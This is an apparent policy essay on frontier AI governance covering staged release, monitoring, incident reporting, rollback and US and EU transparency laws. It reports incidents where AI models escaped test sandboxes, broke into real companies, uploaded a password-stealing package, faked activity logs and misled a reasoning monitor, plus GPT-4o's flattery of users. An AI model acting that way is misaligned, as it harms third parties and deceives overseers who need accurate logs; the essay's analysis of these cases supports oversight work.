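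The model supports staged release only where its assumptions hold. It assumes that the first release is fully reversible, which rules out downloadable weights. It also assumes that expected harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small trial is always a small risk. But a single tester who got help making a pathogen could do enormous damage. The model's households are identical, so testers are never more careful than the public. The regulator doesn't have to predict which harm will appear, but it has to estimate the likely size of the harm and how many testers would reveal it. Both are difficult for a new kind of AI.

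### Adaptation buffers

A trial also gives people outside it time to prepare. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, calls the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training costs fall so fast that keeping a dangerous ability from criminals indefinitely would take increasingly intrusive surveillance and would still fail. She would use the buffer to strengthen defences, for example by helping operators of critical infrastructure secure their systems, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

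Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a new ability, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and researchers can forecast specific abilities earlier, so preparation starts sooner. Staged release also helps with forecasting, because a model available to a few people is good evidence of what many people will soon have.

Current estimates suggest the buffer is short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed models in overall benchmark scores. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months. The software industry normally allows 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public, which would use up all of the shorter gap and almost half of the longer one.

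For Mythos Preview, a lag of six to seven months from the announcement on 7 April would have ended between early October and early November. A lag counted from the public launch of Fable 5 would end in December or early January. On 2 November, 4,458 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software were still unpatched. At the pace of the previous eight weeks, maintainers would need more than three years to patch them all. If half of the reports describe nothing that needs fixing, the work would still take over a year and a half.

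These dates are rough, because benchmark averages may not match the skills attackers need, and one theft of a model's weights could end the buffer overnight. But the mismatch between months and years is so large that it doesn't depend on the exact lag. It favours defences that work without anyone having to find each flaw first. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and detailed logs, all of which would be worth having even if the lag were longer.

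Toner accepts that buffers may be too short if AI advances very quickly, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is far less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### Whom the early stages leave out

Vetted testers have little reason to attack a model the way a criminal would, so developers hire people to imitate attackers. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and other outside groups spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards and found no general way around them. Three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users because, as the company understood it, someone had found a bypass. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)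 describes the bypass as narrow and the flaws it uncovered as minor and within reach of other public models. Even if that is right, general access led within days to a report that months of limited access had not produced.

Early access is also an advantage, and the developer decides who gets it. About 200 organisations had joined Glasswing by June, while Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands to need such tools. The early members could secure their products before smaller competitors had heard of the flaws. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its policy on sharing findings in May, amid pressure from lawmakers and others who thought the restrictions could put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Governments have also begun to influence who gets access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6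 model to vetted partners.

If the conditions for outside release are strict, a developer can keep a model for its own use indefinitely. Nobody outside can then study it, and Solaiman notes that outsiders may not even know it exists. The developer still gets the model's help with research, and the dangers that METR described, such as theft and sabotage, remain. Rules that take effect only with the first outside user would not cover this internal stage, so it needs its own outside testers.

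If the feared danger was not real, releasing a model in stages needlessly delays its benefits to the public. The delay was nine months for the full version of GPT-2, and two months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5. A competitor that skips the stages can win customers during the delay.

An error at the last stage, when the developer publishes the weights, does much more harm, and that stage can come earlier than planned. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the first stage began. Safe use at the earlier stages is weak evidence that publishing the weights will be safe, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5, users could run the model without the filter that diverts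 questions about hacking. A developer considering open weights therefore has to test the model with its safeguards removed.

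## Monitoring, incident reporting and withdrawal after release

Some harms appear only when a model is in general use, even if its developer staged the release carefully. Stopping these harms takes monitoring to detect them, incident reporting to alert the people who can act on them, and rollback to withdraw or change the model. None of these tools requires a forecast of how capable the model will be, but if one fails, the other two may achieve nothing.

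### How the links combine

Suppose that people notice 90% of the harmful faults in a model, that 90% of those reach someone who can act, and that this person ends the harm 30% of the time. The whole process then ends 24% of the harms. That share can't exceed the success rate of the weakest step, which here is withdrawal at 30%. Perfect monitoring would raise the share to only 27%, while doubling the success rate of withdrawal would raise it to 49%.

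Delay also adds to the harm. In an invented example, a fault harms 100 people a day. Monitoring has an 80% chance of detecting it, which takes five days. Reporting it and deciding what to do takes two more days and rollback takes one, so a detected fault lasts eight days. A fault that monitoring misses lasts 90 days, until outsiders trace their complaints to the model.

expected harm = harm per day × (chance of noticing × days if noticed + chance of missing × days if missed)

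That gives 100 × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 90), or 2,440 people.

| Change to the chain | People harmed |
|---|---|
| None | 2,440 |
| Rollback is instant | 2,360 |
| Every step takes half as long | 2,120 |
| Monitoring notices 90% of faults | 1,620 |
| Outsiders trace a missed fault in 45 days | 1,540 |

A faster rollback hardly helps, because nearly three quarters of the original harm comes from faults that monitoring misses. The calculation assumes that a fault harms the same number of people each day. If a fault instead harmed 100 people on the first day and that number doubled daily, it would harm 1,500 people in four days and 25,500 in eight.

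### What developers and outsiders can see

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had thwarted the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). These cases show that monitoring can catch serious misuse, but not how often, because nobody can count the operations it missed.

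A developer's logs show a user asking for code, but not necessarily what the code does to someone else's computer, and victims don't see where the damage came from. In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an automated attacker had taken more than 17,000 actions in its systems within hours. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's testing.

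The number of records also limits monitoring. After discovering that its models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mainly from its own testing and training. A first automated pass selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each of these would have needed about 77 working years. The search confirmed four incidents across seven test runs.

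Checking a sample of transcripts takes less work than checking all of them, but it works only for frequent harms. A developer that reviews a random 1% of its transcripts has a 99% chance of seeing at least one bad case if there are 500, but only a 7% chance if there are seven.

AI reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic tested several monitors on its three main incidents. One that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. Newer monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But Anthropic built those after the incidents, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

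A developer that keeps its logs can search them when it learns of a new danger, so it doesn't have to know beforehand what to look for. But the logs contain private conversations that a thief could steal or a government could demand. Deleting them quickly protects users' privacy better, but then the developer can't search past conversations for dangers it learns of later.

The developer of an open-weight model has no logs to search, so warnings have to come from victims, who may not be able to tell which model harmed them. Monitoring may become more important for closed models. Goemans and colleagues discuss continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing while people use it. Such a model could drift into unsafe behaviour after passing its tests, and only monitoring would reveal the change.

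### What the law requires developers to report

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm. They recommend a reporting system so that governments learn which harms occur in practice. Existing regulators could act on many of the reports, and the rest would show where the law has gaps.

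Three American states have since passed laws that require incident reporting. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* show that all three define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. The European Union's AI Act has a broader definition, and its voluntary Code of Practice adds detailed deadlines.

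| Law | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours after the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
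| Illinois, from January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours after the developer learns enough for a reasonable belief | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| European Union, since August 2025 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

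All three states define catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They also give developers 24 hours to tell a suitable authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that have already hurt someone. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is injured, the developer has no critical safety incident to report, even though it has permanently lost control of the weights. The European Code treats the theft itself as a reportable incident.

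The first real test of California's law came within months. In August 2026 Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The definition of harm was enough to exclude the incident, since nobody is known to have died or been injured, though McCandlish had blamed the compute threshold.

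KQED gives a further reason, that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But only the clause on deception has such an exclusion, and it covers only tests designed to bring out deception. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, and Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Officials could therefore have argued that the deception clause applied, though they would also have had to show that the behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely.

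The office replied that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit is reasonable, since Project Glasswing showed how quickly a large number of reports can overwhelm the people who read them. But *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, explains that the law was also meant to generate evidence for later rules. A definition that leaves out one of the year's most informative incidents doesn't serve that purpose well. The report advises California to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

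Outsiders also cannot tell how well companies are complying. Reports to the state are confidential, and its first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted this problem. The law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

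### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI published its account of the hack anyway, on 21 July 2026, which led Anthropic to search its own records. A confidential report to California would not have prompted that search unless officials had passed it on. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the date of the last disclosure comes from Infosecurity Magazine.

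| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test |
| April | The earliest of three further incidents begins |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing 141,006 test runs and stops its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies its testing partner and the three affected organisations |
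| 30 July | It publishes an account |
| August | It finds the January incident in records that the first search had missed |
| 9 September | It discloses the fourth incident |

In each test, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The third model, an internal research version, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

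Anthropic took between 85 and 114 days to notice the earliest April incident, depending on when in April it began, and six more days to publish, so noticing took more than 90% of the time. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected anything either. A stricter legal deadline would have made little difference. New York's 72-hour deadline would have saved three days out of roughly a hundred, and the 72 hours would have begun only when Anthropic had reason to believe that something had happened.

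Faster reporting also makes reports less accurate. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had described their targets as simulated. In September it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and acted recklessly, and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The American laws let developers amend a first report, which suits corrections like this one, provided that readers don't treat the first explanation as final.

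Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes the company made. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and now runs a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. By default, outside testers must cut off internet access, check that it is off before every test, tell the model which targets are off limits, and monitor each run as it happens. Previously, Anthropic reviewed most evaluations by sampling transcripts afterwards. It also gave METR wide access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

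Anthropic ran these tests on models with their cyber safeguards removed, and it believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary users encounter such behaviour. They are better evidence of how long it can go unnoticed, because Anthropic had complete records of the tests and still took months to find it.

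### Undoing a release

A developer can roll back a model update within days. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to reverse it on 28 April. According to The Decoder (2025), all free users had the earlier version back by the next day, and OpenAI expected to finish with paying users within hours.

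Much of the warning came from users. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the rollback followed widespread complaints, including examples of the model supporting outright delusions. Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its measurements and a small user trial looked good. Those measurements were part of the problem, because the training had given too much weight to users' immediate approval, and people often approve of flattery.

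OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o itself, which was not for safety reasons, went very differently. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT's menu. Some users protested because their work relied on GPT-4o, and others because they had grown attached to its manner. Within about a day Sam Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and he later called the sudden removal a mistake. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by the company's count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

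In April the faulty update was three days old and the previous version was ready to use. By August people had spent more than a year building habits around GPT-4o, the entrenchment Collingridge described. If OpenAI had removed the model because it was dangerous, the same pressure would have pushed the company to bring it back anyway. Developers can reduce that pressure by giving notice, keeping a safe older version available and letting users move over gradually. Notice and gradual change help only if the model is safe enough to stay in use during the transition.

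US law does little to ensure that developers can withdraw a model after release. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 dropped that requirement, and the office that receives incident reports can pass them to other authorities but cannot order a developer to withdraw a model. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

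### Which harms the chain suits

GPT-4o's flattery was the kind of problem that monitoring, incident reporting and withdrawal handle well. It occurred in many conversations, users could see it and post examples, and most cases did limited damage before OpenAI rolled back the update. When harms are frequent, visible and limited, people can learn from the first cases in time to prevent most of the rest.

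Sudden harm leaves no time to report an incident and withdraw the model before the damage is done. Withdrawing the model afterward stops it from causing new harm but doesn't reverse what has already happened. A package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI did its damage within an hour. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically, but it had already collected passwords from a security company, which the model used to get into that company's database.

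Monitoring fails when harms stay hidden. The January incident lasted for hours but went unnoticed for at least six months, even though the first search looked specifically for incidents of that type. A model that tampers with its own logs, as OpenAI's agents did, would make such searches even harder.

Harms that spread can continue after the model is withdrawn. Goemans and colleagues give the example of AI agents in financial markets, whose reactions to one another could escalate into a crash. Shutting down the model that started the crash would not end it, and might make it worse if other firms relied on that model to trade. Stolen weights can also keep spreading after withdrawal, because a thief can make any number of copies.

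### What the chain costs

Monitoring requires a company to read many harmless conversations, or have software read them. Anthropic's first pass selected 1.9% of its transcripts for closer review. At the same rate, a search of a billion customer conversations would flag 19 million, nearly all of them harmless. Few people had reason to object to Anthropic's search because it covered mainly the company's own tests, but customers might reasonably object to having their conversations searched. Some would move to open-weight models that nobody monitors, and the riskiest uses would then go unseen.

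Developers also have reasons to report too little. A company that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds looks worse than one that never searches. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face hack, it warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not show that their models had behaved well. Mission Local reports that Meta has since disclosed that its AI broke into outside systems. Fines are a weak incentive to report. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to report an incident risks at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a developer "large". Whistleblower protections and outside audits give companies a stronger reason to be honest. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

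Some people may still be harmed before an update is withdrawn, and they have not agreed to take part in an experiment. ChatGPT had about 500 million users in April 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. If the update led one user in a million to make a dangerous decision (an invented rate), that would be 500 people, even though monitoring, reporting and withdrawal worked about as fast as anyone could expect. Giving the update to 1% of users first would have cut the figure to five, but it would also have produced far fewer complaints, so OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the problem.

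## Transparency rules when the future is uncertain

Transparency rules make developers disclose their precautions in advance, whereas a government receives an incident report only after something has gone wrong. Supporters often defend such rules as a low-regret measure, meaning one worth having under most plausible futures because it imposes little burden if the danger never comes. To be low-regret, the rules would have to impose little burden if AI progress slows, be useful if it speeds up, and be easy to revise as people learn more.

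In decision theory, the regret of a choice is how much worse its outcome is than the outcome of the best available choice in the same future. Suppose a legislature compares three policies by adding up the harm, lost benefits and compliance costs of each. The figures are hypothetical and in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Cost if progress slows | Cost if progress speeds up | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
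| No new rules | 0 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Disclosure now, stricter rules later if needed | 10 | 600 | 200 |
| Approval before training | 300 | 400 | 300 |

Disclosure has the smallest worst-case regret, though it doesn't have the lowest cost in either future. It also has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of faster progress is between about 2% and 59%, so the legislature can choose it without a precise forecast.

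The advantage of disclosure comes entirely from what the government does later. If officials collect the documents and never act on them, the loss under faster progress is 1,010, and disclosure is worse than no rules in both futures. With a 10% chance of faster progress, disclosure is better than no rules only if the government would act on what it learned at least roughly a quarter of the time.

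### The evidence dilemma

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, describes the choice facing lawmakers as an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, society may suffer serious harm.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, LawAI, 2026) gives examples of both mistakes. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. The International Energy Agency made the other mistake, predicting for over a decade that solar power would level off or decline while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year, a rate that multiplies an industry ninefold in ten years.

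SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence while lawmakers wait. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended this approach to California under the name "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own safety practices, but large developers must publish those practices and follow them. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the published framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights, and what would lead it to update the framework.

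Developers must also publish a report with each new model, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials can then compare a company's conduct with its promises, and lawmakers can see which practices are common before requiring any of them.

Evidence from transparency rules still arrives slowly. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, but the state's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will grow about 18-fold in those fifteen months. Duties triggered by events work better under fast progress than duties tied to dates, because companies that release models more often must also report more often, while a yearly review always leaves a twelve-month gap.

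A company can keep its most capable model for internal use, where transparency duties that begin at release don't apply. Provisions on internal use have to cover that case, but even with a summary every three months, capabilities could grow 1.8-fold between summaries.

### What the laws require companies to disclose

Illinois's law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two American laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Code of Practice calls for more detail, but much of it is for the regulator instead of the public.

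| Rule | Main documents | Main readers | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework from large developers; a report on each new model from all frontier developers | The public | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same two documents, with a new framework published every year | The public | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Safety framework on the same template | The public and auditors | Yearly audits of large developers |
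| EU Code of Practice | Detailed safety framework; a report on how each model complies with it | The European AI Office, for the documents it receives | Outside evaluators in some cases |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the framework New York requires must describe a company's governance, risk thresholds, mitigations and cybersecurity, and address catastrophic risk from models the company uses only internally. Companies can black out limited passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

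These duties seem cheap to comply with. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. That estimate leaves out the work of producing the email's contents, such as safety test results and descriptions of how the company protects its weights. Frontier companies mostly do this work already, so the extra cost is small for them, but it would be larger for a company that had never written a safety policy.

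*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The approach also appeals to people who want heavier regulation later, because it gives them evidence for their case.

Under SB 53, a company can revise its framework whenever its methods change, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives its reasons. The statute's definitions are harder to update because only the legislature can change them. Winter and Bullock use California's vetoed SB 1047 to show how quickly definitions can become outdated. That bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The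 final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define a frontier model and update the definition. SB 53 takes a weaker form of this approach by having a state department recommend updates every year.

Even flexible laws have parts that regulators can't change. The European regulator can adjust which models count as posing systemic risk, but the AI Act requires it to regulate models instead of companies. Winter and Bullock point out that this has caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one with its own legal requirements.

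A published document, unlike a rule, can't be withdrawn. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. Redaction reduces that risk but gives the public less information.

### Preparing to regulate

Disclosure is one part of the strategy that Winter and Bullock call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well in case it becomes necessary. The argument has four premises: AI could transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, it will need some government oversight because of its military uses, and building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

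The last premise does most of the work. If a government could hire experts and set up secure channels in a month, it could safely wait for clear evidence. Since it can't, Winter and Bullock recommend spending heavily on preparation now:

- companies would publish non-sensitive information and report sensitive details confidentially to a federal agency;
- auditors would check both whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it;
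- employees who report serious dangers would have legal protection even if their employer had broken no law;
- governments would pay more for AI experts, and could keep a reserve corps of specialists to call on in an emergency.

They would accept almost any amount of public spending because they think even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would repay the cost many times over. They are much more cautious about rules that could slow innovation.

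By contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will affect the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to adopt it. They also reject calculations like Winter and Bullock's 5%. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record or a precise model for AI catastrophes, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the probabilities as personal judgments that can differ by orders of magnitude.

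"AI as Normal Technology" recommends policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the paper's assumptions turn out to be wrong. It also recommends that governments treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, by funding research on how criminals use AI, monitoring AI use and failures, and telling researchers which evidence would help. Officials judging any AI policy would consider how it would affect the available evidence, alongside its benefits and risks.

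For the dangers that remain, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, acting beforehand to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They call several groups of policies "no regret", including transparency requirements, technical expertise in government, early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Most of these are also on Winter and Bullock's list. Since the two pairs disagree so much about the future, their agreement on these measures is good evidence that the measures don't depend on a particular forecast.

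Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Winter and Bullock about measures that depend on predicting capability growth. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open-weight models and competition, because concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure. They admit that their approach could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Winter and Bullock want strong protection of model weights so that a government keeps the option of controlling what a model is used for.

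Events in 2026 weaken two of Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions. They expected risks to arise mainly from deployment, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests, before any customer was involved. They also expected automated flaw-finding to favour defenders, while Project Glasswing has produced reports much faster than maintainers can fix the flaws. Neither development counts against their support for disclosure, and the first makes disclosure about internal use more valuable.

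Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will at some point be either unnecessary or insufficient. If progress stalls, most of their measures will be redundant. If dangerous AI is imminent, governments may need to impose real restrictions. They don't say what evidence would show that this point has come. The question is urgent because Anthropic has declared that it expects AI to double the pace of its research.

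### Whether anyone can act on the information

California's Office of Emergency Services can receive a report about a dangerous model but cannot order its developer to withdraw it. Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute argues that disclosures matter only if regulators use them, for example by ordering more tests or safeguards and referring serious failures for enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that government must always keep the authority to act when private checks fail.

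Information can change behaviour even when regulators cannot compel it. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face hack prompted Anthropic to search its own records, although no regulator had ordered it to. But this depended on Anthropic's willingness to search and publish.

Radical optionality includes giving regulators flexible legal authority, which seems to answer the objection, but its specific proposals are almost all ways to gather information and build expertise. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company over a contract negotiation. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) admits that giving the government the means to regulate might lead it to regulate where it doesn't need to,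 but expects companies to prefer competent, targeted regulation to whatever an unprepared government would improvise after a public outcry.

Their own fourth premise is a reason not to postpone granting the authority, because passing a law also takes time. Legislatures could pass a conditional power now, such as the power to stop a release after a model fails a specified test, and require elected officials to oversee its use. Winter and Bullock mention such conditional rules as one way to make regulation flexible. This power would place little burden on developers until a model met the condition, though it would burden them more than disclosure if officials applied it wrongly.

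### What companies leave out

Ordinary readers of a published framework can't tell what the company has left out. METR judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested only because it had seen examples that the company withheld.

The American laws also let each company decide how much to promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that under SB 53 a company could state that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks may encourage them to write vague ones, since specific commitments are easier to violate.

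Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which companies disclose the facts and buyers judge for themselves. Disclosure is a weaker protection for AI, because an investor who reads a worrying report can sell the shares, while the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have been a customer.

The usual response is to require audits. Illinois is the first state to do so, and the Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, expects AI auditors to work much as accounting firms do. But KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes the Illinois requirement as a compliance audit, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year by following it. Winter and Bullock propose also auditing whether the framework is adequate. That would close the gap, but auditors would first need an agreed standard, which the science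 of AI evaluation doesn't yet supply.

Companies can use confidential reports to disclose information that they reasonably keep from the public. Winter and Bullock prefer that these reports go to the federal government, because few states can protect such information or make full use of it. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could share the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

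Whistleblowers can also reveal what companies omit. SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risk, so an engineer who discovered a danger while doing other work would have to rely on more general laws.

### Paperwork

American Innovators Network's *How California just got AI regulation all wrong* argues, as David Sacks does, that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. The heaviest duties in the state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but smaller frontier developers still have to publish a report on each new model. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated cost per operation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $80 million. Even a $1 million report would add little more than 1% to that.

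Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* answers the objection that regulation would drive companies out of New York by citing the state's cybersecurity rules for financial firms, which began in 2017 and did not drive Wall Street away. This is weak evidence about start-ups, because banks have many other reasons to stay in New York.

The worry about useless paperwork is better founded. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* criticises the quarterly summaries, which are due even when nothing has changed, and predicts they will become a formality unless the state analyses them and shares what it learns. If ten companies each filed four summaries a year, a small team could read all forty carefully. The law could also allow a one-line statement when a company's assessment had not changed.

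### A first step or a substitute

Lawmakers who have passed a disclosure law may feel that they have dealt with AI, and companies can cite the law when they oppose anything stricter. New York's experience supports this concern. Its legislature passed a bill requiring developers to have reasonable safety protocols, but the governor then negotiated amendments to align it with California's law on many points, as KPMG explains. Illinois's experience is evidence against the concern, because its lawmakers added audits to the same template.

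Winter and Bullock reply that people who favour stricter rules should support disclosure anyway, since it is achievable and doesn't prevent them from asking for more. In April 2026 they considered an international ban on frontier development politically unrealistic. Less drastic restrictions have gained support since then, and Bullock (2026) attributes much of that change to Claude Mythos Preview in *Congress Should Do Something*.

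A disclosure law becomes an obstacle if it also forbids stronger rules. Bullock calls the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Winter and Bullock would have Congress override state rules only after it has decided on a federal rule for the same problem. Congress passed 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a broad override would be very hard to reverse if the federal disclosure rules proved too weak.

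## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Disclosure laws give lawmakers time to learn, but companies keep releasing models in the meantime, and one of those models could do irreversible harm before lawmakers act. Many people who want stricter rules therefore argue that this risk justifies acting early, even if nobody can forecast well what models will do. Economists have studied this kind of argument since the 1970s, at first for forests, lakes and undeveloped land. Their results support early action only under certain conditions, and AI meets some of these better than others.

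### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered land that its owner could develop or leave wild. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land can still develop it later, with better information about the consequences. A calculation that only compares expected benefits on today's information omits the value of being able to decide later. Claude Henry established the same result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

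The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. Suppose a model would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it also causes a loss of 150. The figures are invented and the units arbitrary.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 20 − 0.1 × 150 | 5 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, release only if safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
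| Wait one period, learn nothing, release anyway | 10 − 0.1 × 150 | −5 |
| Release now, and withdraw a dangerous model after a loss of 60 | 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 | 13 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

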